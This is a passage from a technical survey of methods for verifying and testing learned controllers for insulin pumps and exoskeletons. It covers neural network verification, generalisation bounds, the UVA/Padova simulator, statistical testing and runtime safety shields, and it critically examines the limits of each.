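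Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, checked whether neural networks that predict glucose had learned that more insulin should never raise the prediction when everything else is equal. A network can learn the opposite because people take large doses just before meals, and meals raise glucose. If the network's inputs include the insulin but not the meal, it may learn to predict a rise from the insulin.

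Three networks were trained on patient data to predict glucose an hour ahead from the previous 30 minutes of glucose readings and insulin doses. The first was a standard design, and the second processed glucose and insulin separately before combining them. The third had the same structure as the second, but its weights were constrained so that more insulin could never raise the predicted glucose.

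The researchers checked a network by comparing two identical copies of it. Both received the same inputs, except that one insulin dose was up to 0.1 units larger in the second copy. An optimisation program then searched for the largest increase in predicted glucose from the first copy to the second. Each neuron is either on or off, and in either state its output is a linear function of its inputs. The program can therefore treat the network as a set of linear constraints with on–off choices and search all inputs in the allowed range. If the largest increase is zero or less, the property holds throughout that range.

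| Network | Typical error (mg/dL) | Does more insulin ever raise predicted glucose? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46 | Yes |
| Separate processing | 47 | Yes |
| Separate processing with constrained weights | 46 | No (proved) |

For the second network, an extra 0.1 units of insulin could raise predicted glucose by about 26 mg/dL. The networks' typical errors are almost identical, so an accuracy test would not have revealed this fault.

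The first violations involved unrealistic glucose histories, so Kushner and colleagues repeated the search with 10,800 histories from real patients. The worst violations were almost the same size as before. In one history, glucose had fallen to 43 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. Increasing an earlier insulin dose from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the second network's glucose prediction from 181 to 208 mg/dL. A controller that relied on this network might try to correct low glucose by giving more insulin.

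The researchers also allowed doses of up to 10 units, about twice the largest in the training data, and the worst cases stayed the same. The constraints on the third network's weights guarantee the property for every possible input. But the guarantee covers only the direction of insulin's effect, so a network that ignored insulin would also pass. The analysis does not show that a controller using the third network would keep a patient safe.

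### Comparing networks trained on the same data

A verifier can also help a developer choose which network to release. Networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights usually agree on familiar inputs and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. One selection method assumes that networks with a good decision rule will still agree on unfamiliar inputs, while bad networks will fail in different ways.

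The developer first defines a range of inputs that extends beyond the training data. For each pair of networks, the verifier determines whether any input in that range makes their outputs differ by at least *α*. Repeating this with different values of *α* gives the largest disagreement between the two networks. Each network's score is its average disagreement with the others. The method discards the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculates the scores of the rest and repeats until the remaining scores are similar.

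The exoskeleton's out-of-distribution detector also used disagreement between networks, but it measured that disagreement only on the readings it received. A verifier finds the largest disagreement over the whole range of readings before release, without any recordings of unfamiliar conditions.

The method's developers tested it on four tasks, none of them medical. In one, 16 networks had learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. All had done well in training, but 11 did poorly on a much longer track. The method discarded those 11, along with two of the five good networks, and kept the other three. In a task where a car must climb out of a valley, it discarded all four networks that failed under new conditions. It also discarded all nine failures among 16 controllers for internet traffic, and all five poor networks in a test of simple addition.

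The exhaustive search was important to these results. When the developers replaced the verifier with a faster search that follows the network's gradients, the faster search sometimes underestimated the disagreement and kept networks that failed. However, the exhaustive search needs a lot of computation, and the pole task alone took 48,000 verifier queries.

Agreement also doesn't show that the networks are right. Several networks trained on healthy walkers could agree closely on how much torque to give a stroke survivor with a weak ankle, yet all give too little.

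### Bounds on the error for new data

Statistical learning theory provides a different kind of guarantee, called a generalisation bound. It limits how much worse a learned model's average performance can be on new data than on its training data, but does not limit the model's error in any individual state.

Fabiani (2026), in *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems*, derives such a bound for a controller in a closed loop. The method compares two controllers whose training data differ in one sample. Both start from the same state, and the difference between the controllers acts as a disturbance that enters the loop at every step. The resulting difference in loss, a measure of how badly the system did, is at most

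*η* = *κ* × *ζ* × *g*

Here *ζ* is the largest change that replacing one training sample can make to the controller's output, *g* is how much the loop amplifies that change, and *κ* is how strongly the loss depends on the final state. For many training methods, *ζ* shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of training samples.

The amplification depends on how quickly the loop reduces a deviation. If a fraction *q* of each deviation remains after one step, repeated disturbances of size *w* can build up to a deviation of at most *w*/(1 − *q*). With *q* = 0.9, that limit is ten times the size of each disturbance. If *q* is 1 or more, the deviation can keep growing.

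With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the expected loss on new samples then exceeds the average training loss by at most

*η* + (*Nη* + *M*) × √(2 ln(1/*δ*) / *N*)

where *M* is the largest possible loss. Suppose *M* is 1, *η* is 1/*N* and *δ* is 0.05. With 1,000 independent samples, the bound is 0.16. With 25, it is 1.02, which is useless because the loss can never exceed 1. Overlapping windows from the same person are not independent, so a small trial may give no useful bound.

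Fabiani's bound covers new samples from the same distribution as the training samples, so if a controller learned from healthy young adults, the bound does not apply to stroke survivors. Fabiani treats the controller's learning error as a disturbance in the loop and notes that a closed loop may visit states unlike those in the training data. But the proved bound concerns the effect of replacing one training sample, not the size of the learning error in those states. In the control example, a simulated system with two state variables, replacing a sample had less effect as the training set grew from 25 to 1,000 samples.

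Hoang, Quesada and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate joint torque for an arm exoskeleton from electrical signals in the muscles (*EMG-based Torque Prediction for Assistive Exoskeleton Control using Neural Networks*). At every training step, they calculated a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on the network's error, and they stopped training when the bound was lowest. The network predicted torque about as well as conventional models.

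Thirteen people then used the exoskeleton to pick up and place objects. The researchers report that it reduced physical fatigue without making movements slower or less accurate, particularly in new tasks. The bound covers unseen data from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not explain the benefit in new tasks. That benefit is an experimental result for these 13 people, and other tasks or groups of users would need their own tests.

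### When the body differs from the model

The glucose example shows how a correct proof can fail to protect a patient. Its barrier certificate guarantees that glucose stays above 70 mg/dL if insulin sensitivity is between 20 and 60. Suppose exercise raises a patient's sensitivity to 100, which is outside the range the proof assumes. When glucose is 160 mg/dL, the controller gives 1.2 units of insulin, and an hour later glucose is 160 + 10 − 120 = 50 mg/dL.

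A wider range of sensitivities would not fix every error, because the equations themselves can be wrong. Suppose sensitivity is 60, which the proof covers, but insulin acts an hour later than the model assumes. Glucose starts at 160, and no earlier insulin is still active:

- In the first hour, the controller gives 1.2 units, which have no effect yet, and glucose rises to 170.
- In the second hour, it gives another 1.4 units. The first dose now acts, and glucose falls to 170 + 10 − 72 = 108.
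- In the third hour, the second dose acts, and glucose falls to 108 + 10 − 84 = 34.

The controller gave the second dose because the first did not seem to have worked. Delays are a real problem for insulin pumps. Chen and colleagues report that insulin's effect peaks two hours after infusion and can last up to seven hours.

The vancomycin proof also depends on its model. In the earlier example, 1 gram raised the concentration from 20 mg/L to the limit of 40 mg/L. If the drug spreads through a volume 20% smaller than the model assumes, the same dose adds 25 mg/L and raises the concentration to 45 mg/L.

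A developer can find some of these errors by checking the model against recorded data. From a glucose level of 160, the simple model predicts a level between 98 and 146 an hour later. A patient with delayed insulin action would reach 170, so a single recording would show that the model is wrong. The developer could then correct the equations and repeat the proof.

Dutta and colleagues describe an earlier project in which their group fitted a model to each patient's data and added an interval around its predictions to allow for errors. They then verified the controller against this wider set of outcomes. A wider interval covers more of what a real body might do but makes safety harder to prove. In the glucose example, the controller is safe at a starting level of 160 only if sensitivity is no higher than about 83. To cover a sensitivity of 100, the developer would have to make the controller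 give less insulin.

Recorded data can reduce the mismatch between the model and the patient's body but cannot eliminate it. Suppose a developer compares the model with 100 independent nights of recordings, and glucose stays within the predicted range every night. At 95% confidence, the model could still be wrong on up to 3% of nights, or about 11 nights a year. This estimate assumes that future nights resemble the recorded ones. If none of the recordings followed heavy exercise, they provide no evidence about how the patient's body responds to insulin after it.

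## Testing in simulation

A simulation can include many different bodies, faulty sensors and wrongly counted meals, because its model only has to run on a computer, whereas a proof needs a model simple enough to analyse. A controller can also fail in simulation without hurting anyone. However, a simulation covers only the cases that the developer runs, while a proof covers every state in its model.

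The developer creates a virtual user by drawing random values for properties such as body weight and insulin sensitivity. They then draw random disturbances, such as meals and sensor errors, run the controller, and record whether it breaks a safety limit. After many repetitions, the share of runs with a violation is an estimate of the failure rate.

That estimate depends on which users the developer simulates. In the simple glucose model used earlier, suppose starting glucose is equally likely to be anywhere from 140 to 160 mg/dL. If insulin sensitivity is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 60, glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL. If the range is 20 to 100, with the same controller, glucose falls below that level within the first hour in about 12% of runs.

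### The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator

The best-known simulator for testing a medical controller comes from the Universities of Virginia and Padova. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes its first version, which has 300 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. Each patient is a set of values for the 26 free parameters of the Dalla Man model of glucose and insulin. The software also simulates insulin delivery through a pump and the time lag, calibration error and noise of commercial glucose sensors. A day of automatic control takes less than two seconds to simulate, according to the review *Diabetes Technology*.

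The software creates each virtual patient by drawing all the parameters together from a joint distribution, which describes how they vary and which values tend to occur together. When the researchers built the first version, they had reliable distributions only for adults without diabetes, so the variety among the virtual patients was partly assumed. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, explain that the first version kept the variation found in those adults and changed the averages, for example by assuming that children are more sensitive to insulin than adults.

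The 2013 version of the simulator discards virtual patients with implausible physiology. One criterion removes any patient whose combination of parameters is beyond the 95th percentile of distance from the average. This makes the group more believable, but it also removes some unusual patients who could expose a weakness in a controller.

In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing of automatic insulin control. In April, it allowed a clinical trial based on simulation alone. The University of Virginia said this cut development time from several years to six months.

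Dalla Man and colleagues note that the acceptance covered only a single meal for both the 2008 and 2013 versions. Users could simulate several meals, but the results would not be realistic because each virtual patient's parameters stayed constant. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. A 2017 version added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day and extended the simulation from one meal to 24 hours.

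Later descriptions of the simulator's acceptance can be broader than the acceptance itself. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) reports tests of a learned insulin controller on 20 virtual patients in Simglucose, an open-source version of the simulator. It describes the simulator as able to replace animal tests of new treatment strategies for type 1 diabetes, but does not mention that the acceptance was limited to one meal.

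Simulation is most useful for conditions that are too rare or too dangerous to test on people. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, a review that describes a separate simulator from Cambridge, lists lost sensor data, large calibration errors, communication failures, unannounced meals and wrong carbohydrate estimates. Kovatchev and colleagues recommend simulation for testing such extreme conditions and for ruling out poor controllers early. They stress that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people and cannot replace clinical trials.

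### What a series of clean runs can show

Suppose a controller breaks a safety limit in an unknown share *p* of runs. If the runs are independent, the probability that *n* of them in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%, because a clean series would be even less likely at any higher rate:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

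After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. If each run represents a day, the controller could still fail on three or four days a year. Showing that it fails on fewer than one day in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. At two seconds each, those runs would take about 17 hours, whereas a trial in people would need 82 years of recorded days.

If *k* of the *n* runs fail, the upper limit is the value of *p* that solves

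Σ (*n* choose *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *k*. The left side is the probability of *k* or fewer failures, and with *k* = 0 the equation reduces to the previous one. For 300 runs, the limit is 1.6% after one failure and 2.6% after three.

Both limits hold only for the distribution the developer sampled from. In the glucose example, a developer who draws sensitivities from 20 to 60 will get 300 runs without a failure and an upper limit of 1%. In a population whose sensitivities range up to 100, the same controller fails 12% of the time.

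The runs also have to be independent. If a developer simulates 300 virtual patients for 100 nights each, the 30,000 nights come from only 300 bodies. A type of body found in one patient in 200 has a 22% chance of being absent from that group, however many nights the developer simulates. Claims about children rest on just 100 virtual patients. Even if the controller fails for none of them, the upper limit on the share of children for whom it fails is about 3%. For a group of 20 virtual patients with no failures, the upper limit is 14%.

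Reusing the same virtual patients can also invalidate a test. By 2014, 32 academic research groups had used the 2008 simulator, which came with a fixed set of 300 virtual patients. If developers adjust a controller until it works for all 300, those patients have become training data. The absence of failures among them then no longer supports the 1% limit, and a valid test needs newly drawn patients.

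### Alternating training and checking

Statistical model checking uses random simulation runs to test whether a controller breaks a precisely stated requirement more often than an allowed rate. Developers usually apply it after training has ended. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, alternate it with training:

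1. They start with a small region of starting states in which a simple linear controller is provably safe, as long as the device behaves like a linear model.
2. They train a neural network on scenarios from that region. Each scenario combines a starting state with a series of disturbances. The training program makes random changes to the network's weights and moves the weights in the direction that improves results on the worst scenarios.
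3. They check the network on newly drawn scenarios. If it breaks a safety limit or performs too poorly in any of them, they add those scenarios to the training set and return to step 2.
4. If the check finds no failures, they enlarge the region in one dimension and repeat the process. When no network passes in the larger region, they go back to the last one that did and stop enlarging in that dimension.

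The process ends with a network and a verified region. In the experiments, passing the check meant, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of scenarios from the region lead to a failure. A test with a fixed number of runs would need 459 runs without a failure to support the same claim, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 1%.

This confidence level applies to a single check. Each new check gives an unsafe network up to another 1% chance of passing by luck. Over 20 checks, the total chance could reach 18%. A developer who wants 99% confidence in the whole procedure therefore needs a stricter standard for each check.

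Curcio and colleagues tested the method on a cart that balances a pole and on a quadrotor drone. The final region was 6.14 times as large as the provably safe one for the cart and 224 times as large for the drone. If these figures are ratios of volume, which the method tries to maximise, the drone's is larger because its state has 12 dimensions and the cart's has four. Both regions grew by a factor of about 1.57 in an average dimension.

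Four other networks, trained by standard reinforcement learning or variants designed for safety, did much worse. In the original, smaller regions, they broke safety limits in 3% to 14% of the cart scenarios and 5% to 48% of the drone scenarios. Their rewards had levelled off during training, so the training curves did not show these failures.

The final networks also worked on a physical cart and drone, even with a powerful fan blowing at them, while the linear controller failed on the drone in the same wind. But two drone networks that had passed the check in the smallest region failed to complete a course in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified region indicates whether a controller is ready for use. However, the networks with larger regions had also trained for longer, which may explain part of their advantage.

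### A rule for approving or rejecting a controller

A developer also has to decide when to stop testing. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) proposes a rule that applies after every simulated run. The controllers in the study land a simplified, two-dimensional aircraft. A landing counts as safe only if the position, speed and pitch angle are within set limits and both landing legs are in contact with the ground.

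The rule starts by treating every success rate *r* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *S* safe landings and *F* unsafe ones, Bayes' theorem gives

*r* ~ Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*)

This distribution is centred near the observed success rate and narrows as the number of runs increases. The developer uses it to calculate *q*, the probability that the true success rate is at least 95%. The developer approves the controller if *q* is at least 0.95, rejects it if *q* is at most 0.05, and otherwise continues testing. Jiang and Yang required at least 30 runs and allowed at most 100.

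If every landing is safe, *q* reaches 0.95 after 58 runs. The zero-failure formula gives almost the same number, 59, for a failure rate of at most 5%. With one unsafe landing, approval takes 92 runs.

Jiang and Yang applied the rule to 12 controllers. One met the standard for approval, nine met that for rejection, and two were still undecided after 100 runs. One of the undecided controllers had a success rate of 95.7%, so a simple 95% cut-off would have approved it. Its *q* was only 0.57, so the evidence was little better than a coin toss.

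Checking after every run gives a controller more than one chance to pass. A controller whose true success rate is just under 95% would pass in about 8% of test series, either after 58 runs without a failure or after 92 runs with one failure. Jiang and Yang leave a large-scale study of such false approvals to future work. They also caution that a controller may perform very differently if conditions in use differ from those in the simulation.

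Neither Jiang and Yang nor Curcio and colleagues tested their methods on a medical device. A device developer could apply the same statistics to violations of a glucose limit or to badly timed pushes, but would need a realistic distribution of users to sample from, which is harder to obtain for stroke survivors than for carts and drones.

### Searching for natural behaviour that causes failures

Random sampling needs many runs to find a rare failure. An adversarial test searches for failures directly by changing the simulated user's movements until the robot does badly. The results can be misleading, because the search may settle on movements that no person would make. A robot might fail after a tiny, unnatural twitch yet cope with large variations in how people normally move. A developer who judged the robot by that failure would underrate it, and might try to fix a problem that never happens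 in use.

He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, instead look for behaviour that is both natural and harmful to the robot's performance. Their method, RIGID, trains a simulated person to maximise

−*R* − *λD*

Here *R* is the robot's reward, *D* measures how far the person's movements depart from a set of reference movements, and *λ* sets how much weight naturalness gets. If *λ* is 0, the simulated person does whatever makes the robot fail. If *λ* is very large, the person follows the reference movements, and the robot does well.

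A second neural network provides *D* by learning to distinguish the simulated person's movements from the reference ones. The naturalness score is the share of movement sequences that this network misclassifies as reference movements. RIGID repeats the training with many values of *λ* and plots the harm to the robot's performance against naturalness. The outer edge of the plotted points, called the natural-adversarial frontier, shows the worst performance found at each level of naturalness. A smaller area under this edge indicates a more robust robot.

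In Assistive Gym, a physics simulator for assistive robots, He and colleagues tried RIGID on a robot arm that had to scratch an itch on a seated person's arm. Only the person knew where the itch was, and the robot lost reward for touching the body anywhere else. The robot succeeded almost every time with the simulated person it had trained with, but RIGID still found many failures at naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8.

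To check these results, eight people with no experience of the robot used it in virtual reality, and one of the researchers deliberately tried to make it fail. RIGID had found more harmful behaviour than they did at any given level of naturalness. The researcher also found it easier to defeat the robot that RIGID had rated as less robust, and could do so just by extending an arm. This supports the rating, but the comparison covered only two robots. In a separate study, 15 people compared pairs of movements with similar naturalness scores, one from RIGID and one from a user, and saw little difference in how natural they were.

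The researchers then trained the robot further on the failures RIGID found. The area under the frontier fell from 0.630 to 0.473, and the robot still succeeded every time with the original simulated person. The researchers used RIGID both to find the training examples and to calculate the final score, so the improvement might be smaller against failures found another way. Two existing methods for training robust robots did less well. One reduced the area to 0.584 but lowered the success rate to 83%, and the other increased the area to 0.668 with a success rate of 95%.

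Whether a movement counts as natural depends on the reference movements, which in this experiment came from a simulated person. A tremor or muscle spasm is natural for some users of assistive robots, but it would score as unnatural if the reference movements included none. The second network also scores each moment separately, so RIGID may miss failures that depend on the timing of a movement. Naturalness scores also don't measure how often a failure happens. A failure with a score of 0.6 might occur every day or once in ten years, so RIGID can show a developer what to fix but cannot provide a failure rate.

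### Exoskeleton controllers trained in simulation

Some developers use simulation for training as well as testing, and then have to check whether the controller works on real people. In *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation* (2024), Luo, Jiang and colleagues trained an exoskeleton controller entirely in simulation, without experimental data. When people used it, it adapted to several activities and reduced the energy they needed. This was early evidence that such a controller can transfer to people, but overall energy use does not show when in a stride the torque was wrong.

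You and Zhou (2026), in *Exoskeleton Control through Learning to Reduce Biological Joint Moments in Simulations*, use recordings of real people to examine the torque itself. They trained neural networks with a simulated person with 304 muscles, varying the person's height, weight and walking speed. The networks receive the recent angles and angular velocities of the hips and knees and learn to supply torque the body would otherwise have to produce.

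You and Zhou then fed the networks recordings of nine people from Molinaro and colleagues' dataset, made while the exoskeleton's motors were off. They compared the networks' output with the torques the people's joints had produced. The table shows some of the correlations, where 1 means the two curves have the same shape.

| Condition | Hip torque | Knee torque |
|---|---|---|
| Level ground, 0.6 m/s | 0.78 | 0.27 |
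| Level ground, 1.2 m/s | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Level ground, 2.5 m/s | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 5° uphill | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 10° downhill | 0.97 | 0.71 |

The hip results are good even at 2.5 metres per second, which is above the training range of 0.65 to 2. The knee results are much weaker, possibly because the simulated knee is a simple hinge, while a real knee also slides and twists. Level ground and ramps have separate controller networks. When You and Zhou used the level-ground network on ramps, its torques were generally too small.

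Like the R² from a best-fitting line described earlier, correlation ignores errors in the size of the torque. The test also had no closed loop, because the recorded people could not react to the torque. You and Zhou used angular velocities calculated from motion capture because those from the exoskeleton's own sensors differed substantially from them, but a device worn outside a laboratory has to rely on its own sensors. You and Zhou have not yet tested their networks on a physical exoskeleton.

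### Checking the simulator

A simulated failure rate is useful only if the simulator predicts what would happen to real users. The FDA addressed this problem in its draft guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2021). According to a summary by the consultancy RegDesk, the FDA accepts in its later guidance on closed-loop medical devices that animal and clinical studies may not be able to cover every scenario, and that models can supplement or replace some of these studies.

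How much evidence a simulator needs depends on its purpose. An error may waste some time if a developer uses the simulator only to discard poor designs, but could expose people to an unsafe device if the simulator replaces an animal trial. The developer should first check that the software solves its equations accurately, for example by repeating runs with smaller time steps, and then compare its predictions with data not used to build the simulator. These data should cover the intended conditions and include the kind of failure that the developer will count in the safety test.

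Kovatchev and colleagues checked the 2008 version of the UVA/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator against the spread of insulin responses in real patients, glucose curves from a trial in children, and episodes of moderately low glucose that researchers had induced in adults. The results supported the simulator. But *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that in later trials of automatic insulin delivery, low glucose was much more frequent in real patients than in virtual ones. The simulator had underestimated the most acute danger of an insulin pump. More simulated runs would have made the estimated failure rate more precise, but it would still have been too low.

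One reason for the 2013 update was that the 2008 model did not describe insulin's action well at low glucose levels. Insulin's effect on glucose uptake becomes stronger when glucose falls below a certain level, and the 2013 version includes this. Dalla Man and colleagues tested the idea with a simpler model and data from 32 people with diabetes. They fitted the model to readings taken before glucose fell to 60 mg/dL and used it to predict the later ones. As they expected, the predictions were too low, because the simpler model left out the body's defences against low glucose. This is weak support, since a model that exaggerated insulin's effect would also have made predictions that were too low. Stronger support came from a 2014 comparison, in which the updated simulator matched glucose curves from a clinical trial.

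A developer can make this kind of comparison with a past trial by simulating the same types of patients, meals and controller. Suppose the simulator predicts low glucose on 2% of nights, but the trial recorded it on 12 of 200 nights rather than the expected four. If the prediction were correct and the nights were independent, the chance of 12 or more would be less than one in a thousand, so the simulator almost certainly underestimates the risk. The developer could adjust it until it reproduces the 12 nights, but would then need data from a different trial to find out whether the adjusted version predicts any better.

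## Runtime checks and fallback actions

A controller that passes every simulated test will still meet conditions that the simulation left out. Developers therefore add a program that checks the controller during use, and a fallback action for the device to take when the controller may be unreliable. Both can cause harm, because the check may interrupt a good action and the fallback may be worse for the user than the action it replaces.

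Suppose an exoskeleton's controller would push at a dangerous moment on 100 of 10,000 strides, and one in ten of these pushes causes a stumble. Without a runtime check, the wearer stumbles 10 times. Now suppose a detector switches off the motors whenever it flags a stride. If it catches 90 of the 100 dangerous pushes but also flags 5% of the other 9,900 strides, the motors switch off 90 + 495 = 585 times. The 10 missed pushes cause one stumble. If the wearer needs the assistance to stay upright, perhaps 2% of switch-offs also cause a stumble, which adds about 12. The total is then about 13, more than without the check. For a healthy wearer who stumbles on only 0.1% of switch-offs, the total is less than 2.

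The same controller and detector make the device safer for one wearer and more dangerous for the other, and testing the two programs separately would not reveal this. A release test should therefore cover the controller, the check and the fallback together. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends assessing the risks of the complete device and stress-testing the finished version. Manufacturers should also verify the fallbacks, including whether users can do what a fallback requires. The guidance applies to devices that regulate a bodily quantity such as glucose and makes no specific recommendations about machine learning.

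### The four steps of a shield

A shield is a runtime program that blocks or discourages actions it predicts to be unsafe. It works in four steps:

1. **Predict.** A model of the body forecasts what would follow from each action the controller might take.
2. **Compare.** The shield compares each forecast with a safety limit, usually with a margin for forecasting errors.
3. **Block or replace.** If a forecast crosses the limit, the shield removes that action, makes it less likely or substitutes a fallback.
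4. **Return control.** When the danger has passed, the learned controller takes over again.

The exoskeleton's out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores only how unfamiliar the readings are and does not predict what an action will do. A shield does predict this, so it can allow a small insulin dose in an unfamiliar state and block a large one in a familiar state. But the prediction requires a model of the body, and that model may be wrong for the same patients the controller gets wrong.

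### Eight insulin controllers on new patients

Kwon and colleagues tested whether a shield helps controllers that fail on new patients. They used eight methods of safe reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average of a second quantity below a limit. Here that quantity reflected dangerous glucose levels and overly frequent treatment. Because the average is taken over the training conditions, a controller that meets the limit in training can still exceed it for a patient whose body responds differently.

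The simulator extends the UVA/Padova equations to type 2 diabetes and adds exercise and daily rhythms. Every five minutes, the controller recommends a bolus (a single dose of insulin) and an amount of carbohydrate to eat. Background insulin runs at a fixed rate that the controller cannot change. The researchers trained each method separately for three age groups and three forms of diabetes treatment, each time on a single virtual patient. They then tested it for seven simulated days on nine other patients from the same group.

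On their training patients, seven of the eight methods kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 83% to 89% of the time. On new patients, this fell to between 74% and 78%, a loss of 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, or two to three hours a day. The study's two safety targets were more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5. The index weights low glucose more heavily than high glucose. All seven methods met both targets on their training patients, but none met either target on new patients.

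The eighth method, PCPO, kept glucose in range only 37% of the time on its training patients and 39% on new ones. Kwon and colleagues treat this as a training failure rather than a generalisation failure. The size of the other methods' losses depends partly on training with one patient per group, which imitates a shortage of patient data. A developer with recordings from dozens of people might see a smaller drop.

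### What the shield changed

The shield uses a neural network to predict glucose for the next two hours. The network combines several learned patterns of glucose change, weighted to fit the patient's recent readings. The shield takes the few bolus sizes that the controller rates as most likely, pairs each with every possible meal size and forecasts glucose for each pair. It penalises any pair whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold set below 180 mg/dL.

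Some of the shield's rules don't use a forecast. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield pushes the controller towards a rescue meal, such as 15 grams of carbohydrate, and away from any bolus. If glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, it discourages all but the two lowest bolus settings. The results therefore reflect the combined effect of the forecasts and these fixed rules.

| Treatment | Average gain in time in range (percentage points) | Smallest and largest gain | Methods with more variable glucose |
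|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | 4.5 | −0.2 to 8.1 | 0 of 8 |
| Type 2, pump | 7.8 | 2.0 to 14.2 | 2 of 8 |
| Type 2, no pump | 4.4 | 0.7 to 11.8 | 3 of 8 |

The averages in the table cover all eight methods. Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 points for type 1 diabetes, which matches their results only if the two methods that did not improve are left out. The gains of 13% to 14% in their abstract come from two methods in type 2 patients with pumps. Gains for single methods are imprecise because each is based on three training runs. For example, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) gained an average of 7.8 points across the three treatments in the main results, but 3.5 in a separate test that also assumed full compliance.

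The shield did little to improve a poor controller. With PCPO, time in range changed by between −0.1 and 2.9 points, because the shield only adjusts the probabilities of actions the controller already proposes. In type 2 patients without pumps, three methods increased time in range but also made glucose more variable. Kwon and colleagues attribute the variability to rescue meals, which raise glucose abruptly, and consider the trade-off worthwhile. However, high-glucose events became more frequent with all three methods.

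Kwon and colleagues compared the forecasting shield with a simpler one that used only fixed rules. The simple shield blocked boluses when glucose was below 100 mg/dL and falling, required carbohydrate below 70 mg/dL, and forced a correction bolus above 250 mg/dL unless much insulin was still active. For one method, PPO-Lag, in type 1 patients, the simple shield lowered the rate of low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5% but raised the rate of high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2%. With the forecasting shield, the rates were 4.0% and 2.4%. The paper's tables show that the forecasting shield consistently reduced low-glucose events in type 1 patients, but high-glucose events rose slightly with four of the eight methods, contrary to the paper's claim that both consistently fell.

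The simple shield is a weak imitation of the automatic suspension in commercial pumps. It could block boluses but not stop the background insulin, and it forced corrections and meals, which automatic suspension does not do. Its poor results are therefore not evidence against commercial pumps.

Forecasting is also slow. The same evaluation took 2 to 11 seconds with no shield, 25 to 34 seconds with the simple shield and 84 to 434 seconds with forecasts. This may be acceptable for a controller that decides every five minutes. The ankle exoskeleton has less than a hundredth of a second per command, so a shield for it would need a much faster model.

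In the main experiments, virtual patients followed every recommendation that the simulator's safety rules allowed. When they followed only half, the shield still added between 1.9 and 5.0 points of time in range. For this test, the researchers tried four penalty sizes and reported the best result, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. Testing before release should also include a user who is asleep and cannot eat a rescue meal.

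### The shield theorem

Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealised version of the shield. Let *G*(*t*) be the patient's true glucose after an action and *Ĝ*(*t*) the forecast. The premise is that, for any action,

Pr(*Ĝ*(*t*) − *G*(*t*) ≤ *ε* throughout the forecast period) ≥ 1 − *α*

With probability at least 1 − *α*, the forecast exceeds the true value by at most *ε*. If the shield allows an action only when the whole forecast stays at or above 70 + *ε*, then glucose stays at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − *α*, because subtracting an error of at most *ε* from the forecast leaves at least 70.

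With the study's threshold of 80 mg/dL, *ε* is 10. Suppose *α* is 5% and a forecast's lowest point is 82 mg/dL. If the error is within the margin, true glucose falls no lower than 72. If the forecast is 30 mg/dL too high, glucose falls to 52, which is severe hypoglycaemia.

The 95% probability applies to each two-hour forecast separately. A day contains 12 such periods, so if their errors were independent, at least one error would exceed the margin on 46% of days (1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46). Not every such error leads to low glucose, but the guarantee no longer applies when one occurs.

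Another weakness of the guarantee is that it limits how often a dangerous action gets through, but not what fraction of the allowed actions are dangerous. If a dose would lower glucose to 60 on each of 100 occasions, a forecasting model that meets the guarantee's premise can still be badly wrong on five of them. The shield then blocks the dose 95 times and allows it five times, and all five allowed doses cause low glucose.

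### Whether the premise holds for a new patient

Under the theorem, the guarantee for unfamiliar patients depends on the forecasting model rather than the controller. If the model's errors are larger for a new patient, *α* is also larger, and the guarantee weakens even though the shield hasn't changed.

Kwon and colleagues chose a margin of 10 mg/dL because it was about twice the model's typical error, 4.4 mg/dL, on later simulated days held out from training. On a separate test set of unseen patients, the average error was larger, ranging from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes and a pump to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1. It exceeded the margin in five of the nine groups. Fitting the weights to each patient reduced the error by only 1% to 10%.

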